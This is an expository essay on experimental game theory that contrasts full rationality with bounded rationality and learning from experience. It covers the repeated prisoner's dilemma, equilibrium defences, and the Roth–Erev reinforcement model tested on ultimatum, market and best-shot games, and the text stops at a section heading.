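# Bounded rationality and inductive learning in repeated games: the experimental case against full rationality

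## Repeated games, equilibrium and what full rationality assumes

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a repeated game, players face the same choice many times, like two shops that set their prices every week. They might deduce how to play from the rules and the assumption that everyone else reasons too, or they might learn from earlier rounds. Experimenters have been collecting evidence on this since 1950, when Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood had two economists repeatedly play what is now called the prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) recounts that in that experiment and its successors, people cooperated where the theory predicts that they never will.

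### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Researchers usually rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. Two positive numbers, g and l, then describe the whole game. A player gains an extra g by defecting on a cooperator and loses l by cooperating with a defector. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff.

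| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −l, 1 + g |
| **Defect** | 1 + g, −l | 0, 0 |

Osborne and Rubinstein's 1994 textbook uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the player who cooperates gets 0. Subtracting 1 from every payoff and dividing by 2 gives g = l = 0.5. This rescaling should not affect behaviour, and *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), which pooled data from 15 experimental papers, found no sign that it did.

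The single game in the table is the stage game. A supergame is one complete repeated game against the same partner, made up of several rounds of the stage game. A best reply is whatever pays a player most, given what the other player does. In the stage game D is the best reply to C, because 1 + g is more than 1, and also to D, because 0 is more than −l. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. The stage game has exactly one, in which both defect, although both would be better off if both cooperated. (Some other games have an equilibrium only in mixed strategies, which are rules that choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities.)

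### A known last round

When the game is repeated, a strategy is a plan for every round and every history that could lead up to it. Defection is no longer the best reply to every strategy, since a partner may respond in later rounds to what a player does now. But if both players know there will be three rounds, backward induction solves the game by settling the last move first.

Round 3 is the last, so choices there cannot affect later play. Whatever has happened so far, each player earns more by defecting, so both defect and earn 0. Nothing they do in round 2 can change that, so only the round-2 payoff is at stake, and both defect again. The same argument applies to round 1. Both players therefore defect three times and end with 0, although cooperating throughout would have given them 3 each.

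A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies remain in equilibrium from every point the game could reach. This condition rules out empty threats. Without it, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that the player making it would not want to carry out, as long as no one tests it. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, always defecting is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium strategy, however many rounds there are.

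The argument assumes a lot about what the players expect of each other. In round 3 a player needs only to see that defecting earns more. In round 2 the player must also expect the partner to see this in round 3. In round 1 the player must expect the partner to have that same expectation, and each further round adds a layer. A little doubt about whether the partner calculates this way can give even a selfish player who calculates perfectly good reason to cooperate. Suppose a player believes that with probability p the partner will cooperate until someone defects and defect from then on, and that otherwise the partner will always defect. The player could start by cooperating, continue only if the partner does too, and defect in round 3. This plan earns 3 + g against the conditional cooperator and loses l against the defector, while defecting from the start earns 1 + g or 0. Starting with cooperation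 is better whenever p is above l/(2 + l), which is one chance in five when l = 0.5.

### An uncertain last round

Backward induction starts from a known last round. Experimenters remove that known endpoint with a random stopping rule, which Roth and Murnighan introduced in 1978. After each round, a random draw determines whether the supergame continues, and all players know the probability that it will, called the continuation probability, δ (delta). The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so a supergame with δ = 3/4 lasts four rounds on average. Because any round may be followed by another, theorists analyse such a game as an infinitely repeated one.

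Cooperation can now be an equilibrium. A player using the strategy known as Grim cooperates until either player defects, then defects for ever. Against a partner who plays Grim, continued cooperation yields 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ), while defecting at once yields 1 + g and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is thus a best reply when 1/(1 − δ) is at least 1 + g, that is, when δ is at least g/(1 + g), which is one third for g = 0.5. No subgame-perfect equilibrium has the players cooperating in every round if δ is below this threshold. When δ is above it, there is an equilibrium in which both players use Grim, but there is also one in which both always defect, since a player who expects only defection can do no better than defect.

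These are two of a great many equilibria. The folk theorem covers any average payoffs that the stage game can generate and that give each player more than the player could secure against a hostile partner. If δ is close enough to 1, some subgame-perfect equilibrium produces them. In the example with g = l = 0.5, two patient players might average 1 a round by cooperating, 0 by defecting, or 0.5 by taking turns to defect on each other, all in equilibrium. For Osborne and Rubinstein, the theorem shows how people with long horizons can sustain outcomes that short-sighted people cannot, but it also leaves a set of equilibrium outcomes so large that the equilibrium concept "lacks predictive power".

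Osborne and Rubinstein disagree in print about which model suits laboratory subjects who know that they will play exactly twenty rounds. Rubinstein would use the infinite game, because he thinks such people ignore the last round until it is close. Osborne replies that almost any behaviour is consistent with some equilibrium of the infinite game, so agreement with it means little. He adds that the infinite game gives no insight into how cooperation varies with the payoffs or the number of rounds. He accepts that subgame-perfect equilibrium fails to describe what people do in the finite game, which he attributes to backward induction.

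### What full rationality assumes

Full rationality in games combines several assumptions that can fail separately. One is that players know the actions open to everyone, the payoffs, and either the number of rounds or δ. An experimenter can nearly guarantee this with clear instructions and a practice round.

Full rationality also assumes that players can calculate without limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, a perfectly rational agent has complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve whatever optimisation problem the choice presents. Most formal theories add logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows everything that follows from what it already knows. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out the odd consequence that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute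 it, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

Equilibrium also requires players to have correct expectations about each other, which they cannot form from knowledge of the game and perfect logic alone. When Grim and always defecting are both equilibrium strategies, a player who cannot tell which one the partner has in mind cannot deduce the best reply. Finally, the deductive argument assumes that all of this is common knowledge: everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The layers of expectation in the three-round game depend on this assumption.

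Chess shows how far real play can be from the idealisation. Osborne and Rubinstein observe that an algorithm exists that would solve chess, so the game is trivial for fully rational players and has only one possible outcome. The model leaves out the players' abilities, which mostly decide real matches. Herbert Simon coined the term bounded rationality in the 1950s for his alternative, a theory of choice by people with limited knowledge, memory and powers of calculation. The term does not specify how such people choose.

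Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, argued that deduction breaks down in complicated situations because human logical ability is limited and because people cannot rely on others to be perfectly rational, so they have to guess what others will do. In his account, people instead look for patterns, adopt a working hypothesis, act on it, and drop it once it has failed often enough. Inductive learning, in the broad sense, means forming expectations or habits from past rounds instead of deducing play from the rules of the game. A habit may be as simple as repeating choices that earned high payoffs, and an expectation may be just a tally of the partner's past choices.

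Osborne and Rubinstein distinguish two interpretations of equilibrium. In the deductive interpretation, players infer each other's behaviour from principles of rationality alone. In the steady-state interpretation, they know the equilibrium from long experience of similar situations. Experienced players who end up in equilibrium may therefore have learned to play it. If beginners miss it, that counts against the deductive interpretation but not against the steady-state one. For this reason, how play changes over time is often better evidence than average play.

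### How a laboratory test works

Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) describes a typical experiment. In it, 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles played prisoner's dilemmas anonymously through computer terminals, with neutral labels in place of "cooperate" and "defect". They earned a dollar for every 200 points, plus a $5 show-up fee, and left with an average of $18.94. When pay is proportional to points, subjects actually face the payoffs in the game's table. Roth and Murnighan's 1978 experiment did not pay this way. Its subjects played against a pre-programmed strategy, and the best scorer won a prize.

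Even careful payment does not fully control what participants want. Someone who cooperates may be reasoning perfectly well but care about the partner's earnings, so a prediction can fail because it assumed the wrong preferences, even if the player is rational. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, avoided much of this problem by using constant-sum games, in which one player can gain only at the other's expense. In every round each player had some chance of winning a fixed 4 cents, which also meant that the predictions did not depend on attitudes to risk.

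Under partner matching, people play every round with the same opponent, whereas stranger matching gives them a new one each round. Experiments on repeated games commonly keep partners together for one supergame and then reshuffle them. If people expect to meet again, or to influence someone they will meet later, they are in effect playing one long game. Dal Bó therefore arranged the pairs so that no two students met in more than one supergame and no student's choices could affect the behaviour of that student's future partners. In half of his sessions, a die decided whether play continued, with a continuation probability δ of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. The other half used fixed lengths of one, two and four rounds, equal to the expected lengths under the die. This let him distinguish people's response to an open-ended future from their response to a longer game.

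What players see between rounds limits what they can learn. In the experiment by Erev and colleagues, players knew the winning probabilities, and after each round they saw the opponent's action and whether they themselves had won. If they had seen only their own winnings, they could still have formed habits, but they could not have based expectations on the opponent's past choices.

People's choices change a great deal with experience. In Dal Bó's one-shot games under the die, 26 percent of choices were cooperative in the first match and 5 percent in the tenth, and he based most of his analysis on the fourth match onwards. Dal Bó and Fréchette used their pooled data to estimate first-round cooperation in the game with g = l = 0.5. Raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 lifts their estimate from 49 to 62 percent in people's first supergame and from 20 to 81 percent in their fifteenth, so a researcher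 who looked only at the first supergame would conclude that the future has little effect on cooperation.

A common way to score a theory against data is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and observed rates. A prediction of 40 percent when the observed rate is 50 percent has a squared gap of 0.01. The score means little if the model's parameters were estimated on the same data, since a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the sample. Erev and colleagues therefore estimated parameters on 30 randomly drawn games (in-sample fit) and then predicted play in 10 new ones (out-of-sample prediction). A model with five free parameters fitted the 30 games best, with an error of 0.0211 against 0.0215 for a two-parameter rival. On the new games the two-parameter model did better, with an error of 0.0273 against 0.0284. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting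 Cooperation with Learning Models*, run a similar check on existing data by dividing 161 experimental sessions into ten groups and predicting each group with parameters estimated on the other nine.

All the models that Erev and colleagues compared are false, in the sense that enough data would show they are not exactly right. Researchers had already disagreed about what such a rejection implies. In 1987 O'Neill published an experiment in which play seemed close to equilibrium. Brown and Rosenthal reanalysed his data in 1990 and rejected the equilibrium hypothesis, and O'Neill replied that a theory can be close without being exactly correct. Whether a theory is close enough depends on the alternative. For someone who wants to predict how a new pair of people will play a game, the obvious alternative is to watch other pairs play it first.

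Erev and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure called the equivalent number of observations (ENO), which is the number of pairs one would have to watch to predict a new pair as well as the model does. S² is the variance among pairs who play the same game, and M is the model's mean squared error. The average of m observed pairs predicts a new pair with an expected squared error of S² + S²/m, because both the new pair and the average vary. Setting this equal to M and solving for m gives ENO = S²/(M − S²). If S² were 0.03 and M were 0.04, the model would predict as well as the average of three observed pairs. ENO also depends on how much pairs differ from one another. When they hardly differ, watching a single pair reveals nearly everything, so even an accurate theory has a low ENO.

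## The case for equilibrium

Few economists who use Nash equilibrium believe that real people can calculate without limit. They defend the concept on several independent grounds, so an experiment that undermines one may not affect the others.

### Deducing equilibrium

In his 1950 doctoral thesis, John Nash asked what a rational prediction of rational players' behaviour would look like. It should be unique, the players should be able to deduce it, and knowing it should give none of them a reason to act differently. Only a Nash equilibrium meets the last condition, because under any other prediction at least one player who believed it would want to deviate. But the argument assumes a theory that predicts a single outcome, and Mailath (1998) objects in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* that whether any theory can do so is the point at issue.

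Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what players must know about each other for equilibrium to follow. If each of two players is rational and knows their own payoffs and the strategy the other has chosen, the two strategies are best replies to each other. Usually, though, each player has only a conjecture, a set of probabilities for the other's possible strategies. If both players know all the payoffs, and each knows the other's conjecture and knows that the other is rational, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

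Colin knows that Rowena is rational, what her payoffs are and what she expects of him, so any strategy he thinks she might use must be a best reply to her conjecture about him. By the same argument, any strategy she thinks he might use must be a best reply to his conjecture about her. The two conjectures therefore form an equilibrium.

Equilibrium in a two-player game does not depend on common knowledge, although many theorists, including Aumann, had written that it did. Each player must know the other's conjecture, but need not know that the other knows theirs. With three or more players, the conjectures must be common knowledge, and any disagreement between the players about probabilities must come only from differences in their information. Aumann and Brandenburger constructed examples to show that none of these conditions can be dropped.

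In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, every Nash equilibrium leads to defection in every round. If Rowena and Colin meet the conditions, each must expect the other to defect throughout. Cooperation is a sign that some condition has failed, but the failure may have nothing to do with how well either of them reasons.

Knowledge of the other's conjecture is the condition most likely to fail. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about customers, and so knows what he expects of her, but they say they "don't want to make too much of it". Mailath thinks that assuming such knowledge is hardly an improvement on assuming equilibrium. He describes a team whose output depends on its least hard-working member. High effort is worth 5 to a worker if everyone else works hard and 0 if anyone does not, while low effort is worth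 3 whatever the others do. Working hard is therefore the better choice if the chance that someone else is slacking is below 40 percent. Bruce expects the others to work hard, so he does too. Sheila expects slacking, so she slacks. Both are rational and know the payoffs, but they are not in equilibrium because Bruce is wrong about Sheila. He could not have deduced that she would slack, since all working hard and all slacking are both equilibria.

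### Experience in place of reasoning

Nash's thesis contains a second interpretation, which he called mass action. He imagined a large population of participants for each position in the game, with one person drawn at random from each population every time the game is played. These people need not understand the structure of the game or reason in any complex way. They only gather evidence on how well the available strategies do. If the share of people using each strategy is stable, they learn which strategies do best against that mix and use only those. The shares then form a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium may be mixed even if no individual randomises, because facing a random member of a population split evenly between two actions is like facing one person who chooses between them by tossing a coin.

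Nash never published this interpretation, and it remained largely unknown for four decades, according to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar held when Nash received the Nobel prize. The interpretation is an early version of the steady-state view, in which people with long practice at one game are the most likely to be in equilibrium. This is why defenders of the view are interested in professional athletes.

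Nash assumed that the shares would be stable, and whether learning leads to stability is a separate question. Even a stable population may be out of equilibrium. Jörgen Weibull, a speaker in Kuhn and colleagues, distinguished people who will take up a promising strategy that nobody is using from people who only copy others. Innovators can come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium, but copiers can get stuck elsewhere. If everyone in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma cooperates, copiers have no defector to copy and never find out that defection earns more. Such a state is fragile, because a few accidental defectors would earn more and attract imitators. Weibull showed that if copiers favour strategies that earn more than average, any resting point that survives small disturbances of this kind is a Nash equilibrium.

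Repeated games pose a harder problem for mass action because people must now learn the payoffs of plans for a whole supergame. If plans respond only to the partner's past choices, a plan for three rounds must specify one choice for the first round, two for the second and four for the third, which makes 128 possible plans. A plan for ten rounds must specify 1,023 choices, and the number of possible plans has 308 digits. Nobody can gather evidence on more than a tiny fraction of them. People have to compare a few simple plans or carry lessons over from one situation to another, and what they end up playing may depend on how they do this. Mailath considers learning the best available justification for Nash equilibrium, but reports that models of this kind give little support to backward induction.

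### A reputation for cooperating

In the three-round example, the partner followed a fixed rule, and doubt about the partner gave even a selfish player good reason to start by cooperating. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) analyzes what happens when the partner may be just as calculating as the player and can exploit that doubt.

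Colin believes there is a small probability p that Rowena can play only tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Colin's previous choice. Otherwise she is rational and selfish, as he is. Kreps and colleagues looked for sequential equilibria, in which each player's strategy is optimal from every point onwards, given beliefs that the players update as they watch each other.

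A rational Rowena has a reason to protect her reputation for playing tit for tat. If she ever departs from it, it becomes common knowledge that she is rational, backward induction applies, and both players defect and earn 0 for the rest of the game. She will therefore always answer a defection with a defection, because cooperating would reveal that she is rational and also cost her money in the current round.

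Suppose that n rounds remain. Colin can cooperate until Rowena first defects and then defect in every later round. He earns n if she is the tit-for-tat player and otherwise loses at most l, so his expected total is at least pn − l. If he defected in the round before, he first has to cooperate through one round of retaliation, which reduces this lower bound to p(n − 1) − 2l.

Rowena can secure nearly as much by imitating tit for tat. Colin does no worse against this imitation than against her equilibrium strategy, so his minimum payoff still holds. A tit-for-tat player's total never differs from the partner's by more than 1 + g + l, the difference created by one unanswered defection. Subtracting this from Colin's minimum leaves Rowena with at least p(n − 1) − 1 − g − 3l.

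Suppose Colin has just cooperated and Rowena is deciding whether to defect. If she defects, she earns at most 1 + g now and nothing afterwards. If she cooperates, she may lose l now, but she preserves her reputation for the n − 1 rounds that follow. With g = l = 0.5, defecting is worth at most 1.5 and cooperating at least p(n − 2) − 3.5. She is therefore certain to cooperate when more than 2 + 5/p rounds remain, which is 52 rounds if p is one in ten.

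Colin can foresee this, and early defection loses him more than it gains because Rowena retaliates. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on p and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. In the example with p at one in ten, the limit is 166 rounds, whether the game lasts a thousand rounds or a million. If we also exclude any equilibrium in which both players do worse than in another, nobody defects before the last 53 rounds. These limits are loose. With g = 0.5 and l = 1, the second would allow defection in the last ten rounds even if Colin were certain that Rowena could play only tit for tat. Kreps and colleagues point out that defection should then occur only in the last round.

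Neither player actually has to be committed to tit for tat. Suppose that Rowena is rational and Colin knows it, but she is not sure that he knows. She still plays tit for tat, hoping he will believe she is committed to it, and Colin pretends to believe this because he benefits too. Two selfish, perfectly rational people could therefore cooperate for most of a long game and stop near the end, so early cooperation does not by itself refute rationality.

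But the same method can explain almost anything. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that a theorist can produce every outcome the folk theorem allows in the infinite game by changing the kind of irrationality that players suspect in each other, even if the probability of that irrationality is arbitrarily small. Similarly, according to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible, along with nearly any other outcome that gives each player more than a hostile partner could hold them to.

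The model therefore has content only if something other than the behaviour it is meant to explain determines which types people suspect. Tit for tat is at least a plausible type for them to suspect. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) classified about 40 percent of its 94 players as lasting conditional cooperators, and Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* judged the reputation model a good predictor in a direct test. It is still hard to believe that students in a laboratory compute such an equilibrium, since Kreps and colleagues did not write one out in full because play in the final rounds is so complex.

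### Mistakes that cost little

People who miss the best reply may lose very little. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the amount of the bid. Suppose four risk-neutral bidders, who care only about average earnings, each have a private value for the item drawn at random from $0 to $10, with every amount equally likely. In equilibrium they each bid three quarters of their value. Someone with a value of $5 should bid $3.75, which wins one time in eight and earns 15.6 cents on average. A bid of $4.25, which is 50 cents too high, earns 13.6 cents on average, only 2 cents less.

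Laboratory subjects bid more than this equilibrium predicts. In *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, Harrison (1989) argued that researchers should measure such deviations by the expected earnings people give up, not by the size of the error in their bids. He concluded that, on that measure, the evidence was too weak to reject the simple equilibrium models. This is known as the flat-payoff criticism because payoffs hardly change near the best choice.

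Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) replied to Harrison in a comment with the same main title, *Theory and Misbehavior of First-price Auctions*, and defended the experiments he had criticised. Harrison reported median losses, and a bidder in the middle of the range seldom wins, so almost any bid appears to lose little. In the example above, the person with the $5 value would give up less than 16 cents by not bidding. Cox and colleagues quote Daniel Friedman's remark that, by Harrison's reasoning, misbehaviour would be negligible even if four or more subjects bid at random. The losses were larger over a whole experiment. In one series, risk-neutral bidding would have earned subjects an average of $48.42, but they earned $22.48.

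They had also tested directly whether low stakes explained the high bids. Tripling the payoffs had no significant effect. When Smith and Walker multiplied them by as much as 20, bids moved slightly further from the risk-neutral prediction, though again not significantly. This is strong evidence against the idea that people overbid because bidding accurately is not worth the effort, but weaker evidence against equilibrium, since a person who dislikes risk will bid more to improve the chance of winning. Cox and colleagues favoured an equilibrium model in which bidders differ in how much they dislike risk.

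Fudenberg and Levine (1997), in *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, calculated how much money players lost by not choosing best replies in several experiments. They took into account that people can learn only from what they see. In a game with successive moves, a player may never find out how an opponent would have responded to a move the player did not make, so a mistaken belief about that response can persist through any amount of experience. Average losses ranged from 3 to 64 cents per player, with stakes between $2 and $30.

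Losses of a few cents are weak evidence for equilibrium because they can be consistent with a wide range of behaviour. They implied a narrow range of outcomes in only one of the three experiments in *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*. A long prisoner's dilemma shows how wide the range can be. If two people both play Grim for 100 rounds, each earns 100. The best reply to Grim is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 100.5 when g = 0.5. Each player is therefore only half a point short of a best reply, even though they cooperate in every round and equilibrium predicts no cooperation.

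Nash made a similar point about Dresher and Flood's experiment, in which two subjects played 100 rounds. He objected that the rounds were not independent tests of the stage game's equilibrium. He argued that a pair of Grim strategies was nearly in equilibrium, and that 100 rounds were too many for anyone to reason back from the last to the first. This is a good defence of the two subjects, but it leaves the theory without a prediction, because if half a point in 100 is close enough, constant cooperation and constant defection both count as equilibrium play.

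The game theorist Ken Binmore defends the more limited claim that people in the laboratory will play an equilibrium only if the game is simple, the pay is adequate and they have enough time to learn by trial and error. The steep fall in cooperation over ten matches of Dal Bó's one-shot game fits this claim well. But none of the three conditions is quantified, so a defender of equilibrium can respond to any failure by asking for higher pay or more practice. To test the claim, an experimenter has to vary the conditions and see whether play moves towards equilibrium. In *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, Samuelson (2005) lists experiments that varied the stakes and the players' experience in the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses.

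### What would count against equilibrium

If people play a simple game many times against new, anonymous partners, for enough money that mistakes are costly, three results together would count heavily against equilibrium: their play settles somewhere else, they keep passing up substantial earnings that their own experience has shown to be available, and higher pay makes no difference. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, the last round is especially informative because reputation has no value there. If experienced players still cooperate in that round, a defender of equilibrium has to argue that they care about their partner's earnings, and should be able to show this in another game. Equilibrium would also fail as an approximation if a rival model, with parameters fixed beforehand, predicted play in new games more accurately.

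## The case for learning from experience

Nash's mass-action argument uses learning to explain how people reach an equilibrium, then uses the equilibrium to predict what they will do. Other researchers base their predictions on the learning process itself. They write down a rule for how a player's choices change after each result, start it from the choices people make when they first meet a game, and calculate how play develops from there. Play may reach an equilibrium, or it may stay away from one for longer than any experiment lasts. The rule also predicts how fast play changes and in which direction, and an experimenter can check both in an afternoon.

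### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist Edward Thorndike reported in 1898 that animals become more likely to repeat choices that have led to good outcomes. Psychologists call this the law of effect and have since found it in people and animals in many settings. They also found that learning is fast at first and then slows. In many tasks, the time T that a person needs on the Pth attempt fits the power law of practice, T = aP⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants. If the first attempt takes 100 seconds and b is 0.5, the fourth takes 50 seconds and the sixteenth takes 25.

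In 1955 Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published a mathematical model of learning that obeys the law of effect. In such models, each result directly changes the probability of a choice. For example, a success might close a tenth of the gap to certainty, raising a probability of 50 percent to 55. The size of the change depends on the current probability but not on the amount of past experience, so learning need not slow down as the power law requires. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, wanted a model of play that obeys both laws.

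Psychological research suggests that people do learn from results. Arthur gave a reason why even people who reason perfectly might have to. In his bar problem, 100 people decide independently each week whether to go to a bar, which is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them come. They know only how many came in past weeks. If everyone deduced that 40 people would come, all 100 would go, and if everyone deduced that 80 would come, nobody would go. Any definite forecast that everyone shares will therefore be wrong. The problem does have a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each person goes with a probability of about 60 percent, but the attendance record gives people no reason to play it.

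Arthur simulated the problem on a computer. He wrote several dozen simple forecasting rules and gave each of the 100 simulated people a random set, such as 6, 12 or 23. Each person acts on whichever of their rules has been most accurate so far. If the last five attendance figures were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, someone using the rule "same as last week" will forecast 35 and go, while someone using "same as five weeks ago" will forecast 76 and stay at home.

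Average attendance always settled at 60, although the weekly figure kept fluctuating. At any time about 40 percent of the forecasts in use were above 60 and the rest were below, but people never stopped switching between rules. Arthur explained the balance by imagining that 70 percent of forecasts stayed above 60 for a while. Only about 30 people would then come, which would discredit the high forecasts and send people back to the low ones. This correction works only if the available rules cover the range of possible forecasts reasonably well. If every rule predicted fewer than 60, everyone would go every week.

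These people were simulated, so the result is not evidence about how real people think, but it shows that a crowd can match an equilibrium on average even if nobody in it has worked the equilibrium out. Arthur notes in *The El Farol Bar Problem* that Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the problem into a formal game, the Minority Game, in 1997.

### Learning from payoffs

In reinforcement learning, a player chooses an action more often the higher its past payoffs have been. In Roth and Erev's version, a player has a number called a propensity for each action. After each round, the player adds the payoff to the propensity of the action taken and leaves the other propensities unchanged. The probability of choosing an action is its propensity divided by the sum of all the propensities.

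A player with two actions and a propensity of 5 for each chooses either one with probability one half. If the player tries the first action and earns 4, that action's propensity rises to 9 and its probability to 9/14, or 64 percent. If both propensities had started at 100, the same payoff would have raised the probability to only 104/204, or 51 percent. Propensities grow as payoffs accumulate, so a payoff of a given size gradually comes to change the probabilities less, and learning slows with practice, as the power law describes.

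Even a poor action becomes more likely after a player takes it, as long as its payoff is positive. If the first action had earned 1 instead of 4, its probability would still have risen, to 6/11. Better actions tend to prevail because they are reinforced more each time they are taken, but early luck can keep a worse one in use for a long time.

A player can follow this rule without knowing the other side's payoffs, or even that there is another side. Roth and Erev chose it partly for that reason. They wanted a model that used only what subjects could see during the experiment, and they avoided assumptions about beliefs, which the experimenter cannot see. They also tried three modifications of the rule.

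The first modification, a cutoff, permanently sets an action's probability to zero once it falls below 1 percent. The second, experimentation, gives a small part of each payoff, usually 5 percent, to the neighbouring actions. A proposer who demands 7 out of 10 and gets it adds 6.65 to the propensity for 7 and 0.175 each to those for 6 and 8. This keeps the neighbours of a successful action in occasional use and reflects what psychologists call generalisation, the finding that rewarding one choice also strengthens similar ones. The third modification, forgetting, shrinks every propensity by 0.1 percent after each round. This does not immediately change the probabilities, but it stops the total propensity from growing once it reaches about a thousand times the average payoff, so new results always have some influence.

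### Learning from what others do

In belief learning, a player uses opponents' past actions to estimate what they will do next, then responds to that estimate. Its simplest form is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. The player treats the frequency of each of the opponent's past actions as the probability that the opponent will take it next, and chooses the best reply. The play was "fictitious" because Brown imagined a player simulating the game mentally, but researchers now apply the rule to rounds that people actually play.

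Mailath's story of Bruce and Sheila can be simplified to a team of two. Slacking still pays 3. Hard work pays 5 if the other person also works hard and nothing otherwise, so it is the best reply if the other person works hard more than 60 percent of the time. Bruce starts out as if he had already seen Sheila work hard twice and slack once, an estimate of 67 percent, so he works hard. Sheila starts out as if she had seen Bruce work hard once and slack twice, so she slacks. After the first round, each has a count of two and two. Their estimates are now 50 percent, below the 60 percent needed to justify hard work, so both slack in the second round. Seeing each other slack lowers their estimates further, so they keep slacking in every later round.

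Different starting counts can lead them to the other equilibrium. Suppose Bruce starts as if he had seen Sheila work hard in four rounds and slack in one, and Sheila starts as if she had seen Bruce do each once. In the first round he works hard and she slacks. His estimate that she will work hard falls from 80 to 67 percent, which is still high enough for him to keep working hard, while her estimate for him rises from 50 to 67 percent. Both work hard in the second round and continue to do so. Bruce could not have corrected his mistake about Sheila by reasoning, but it disappeared after one round of observation.

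The same experience can push a reinforcement learner and a belief learner in opposite directions. In the first round Sheila slacks, earns 3 and sees Bruce working hard. Under Roth and Erev's rule, earning 3 makes her more likely to slack again. Under fictitious play, seeing Bruce work hard brings her closer to working hard herself. Fictitious play does not converge in every game, and neither rule has to account for all learning. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, use a version of experience-weighted attraction (EWA), a model that includes both kinds of learning as special cases.

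Roth and Erev ruled out fictitious play for the sequential games they studied because its standard form requires players to see each other's complete strategies. When a responder refuses a demand, the proposer doesn't learn which smaller demands the responder would have accepted.

### Three games with lopsided equilibria

Roth and Erev tested their rule on three games that people had already played in the laboratory. Roth and three colleagues had run the first two in 1991 in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States. Subjects played ten rounds against changing opponents and kept the same role.

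In the ultimatum game, a proposer and a responder divided 1,000 tokens in units of 5. If responders care only about money, they should accept any positive amount, so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium the proposer demands 995 or 1,000. In the market game, several buyers, usually nine, each offered a price for an object worth 1,000 tokens to any of them and nothing to the seller. The seller could accept or refuse the highest offer, and a refusal left everyone with nothing. Competition between buyers should push the price to 995 or 1,000, giving the seller practically everything.

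The third game, "best shot", came from Prasnikar and Roth (1992), in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, who wanted games for which rival explanations of bargaining behaviour made clearly different predictions. One player chooses how many units of a shared good to provide, and the other sees that number before choosing too. Both benefit from the larger of the two quantities, not their sum. The first four units are worth $1.00, $0.95, $0.90 and $0.85 to each player, the fifth is worth $0.80, and every unit costs its provider $0.82. If the first player provides nothing, the second does best to provide four units, which earns the second player $0.42 and the first $3.70. If the first player provides anything, the second does best to provide nothing. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the first player therefore provides nothing and the second provides four units.

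In all three games one side should take nearly everything, but play differed greatly among them. In the market, bids varied widely in the first round. By the tenth, play had reached equilibrium in all four countries, and between almost 40 and over 70 percent of bids were at the highest possible prices. In the best-shot game, when subjects knew each other's payoffs, every first player had learned before the tenth round to provide nothing. When they knew only their own, play moved in the same direction but more slowly.

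Ultimatum play did not approach the equilibrium, and the countries grew less alike with experience. In the first round, the most common demand was 500 in every country. In the tenth, it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia but 600 in Israel, and Japan had peaks at 550 and 600.

To test whether one rule could produce all of these results, Roth and Erev simplified the games. For example, they limited ultimatum demands to whole numbers from 1 to 9 out of 10. They set the starting propensities to match what subjects did in the first two rounds, with a total of 10 per player, and ran each simulation 100 times. The simulated markets went to the top price, and the simulated first players in the best-shot game learned to provide nothing. In the ultimatum game, the most common demand in the typical Israeli simulation moved from 5 to 6 by about the fourth round. In the typical Slovenian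 simulation it was still 5 after 1,000 rounds, and the simulations for the United States and Japan fell in between.

Roth and Erev also ran each game from random starting propensities, and the results still differed between games. The markets went quickly to the top price. In half of the best-shot simulations, the first player's rate of providing nothing was above 90 percent by round 300. But in the ultimatum game with the cutoff, 9 was the most common demand in only 5 of 100 simulations after 100,000 rounds. The difference therefore comes from the games themselves, not from the simulated ultimatum players having started near an even split.

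### Why the same rule gives different results

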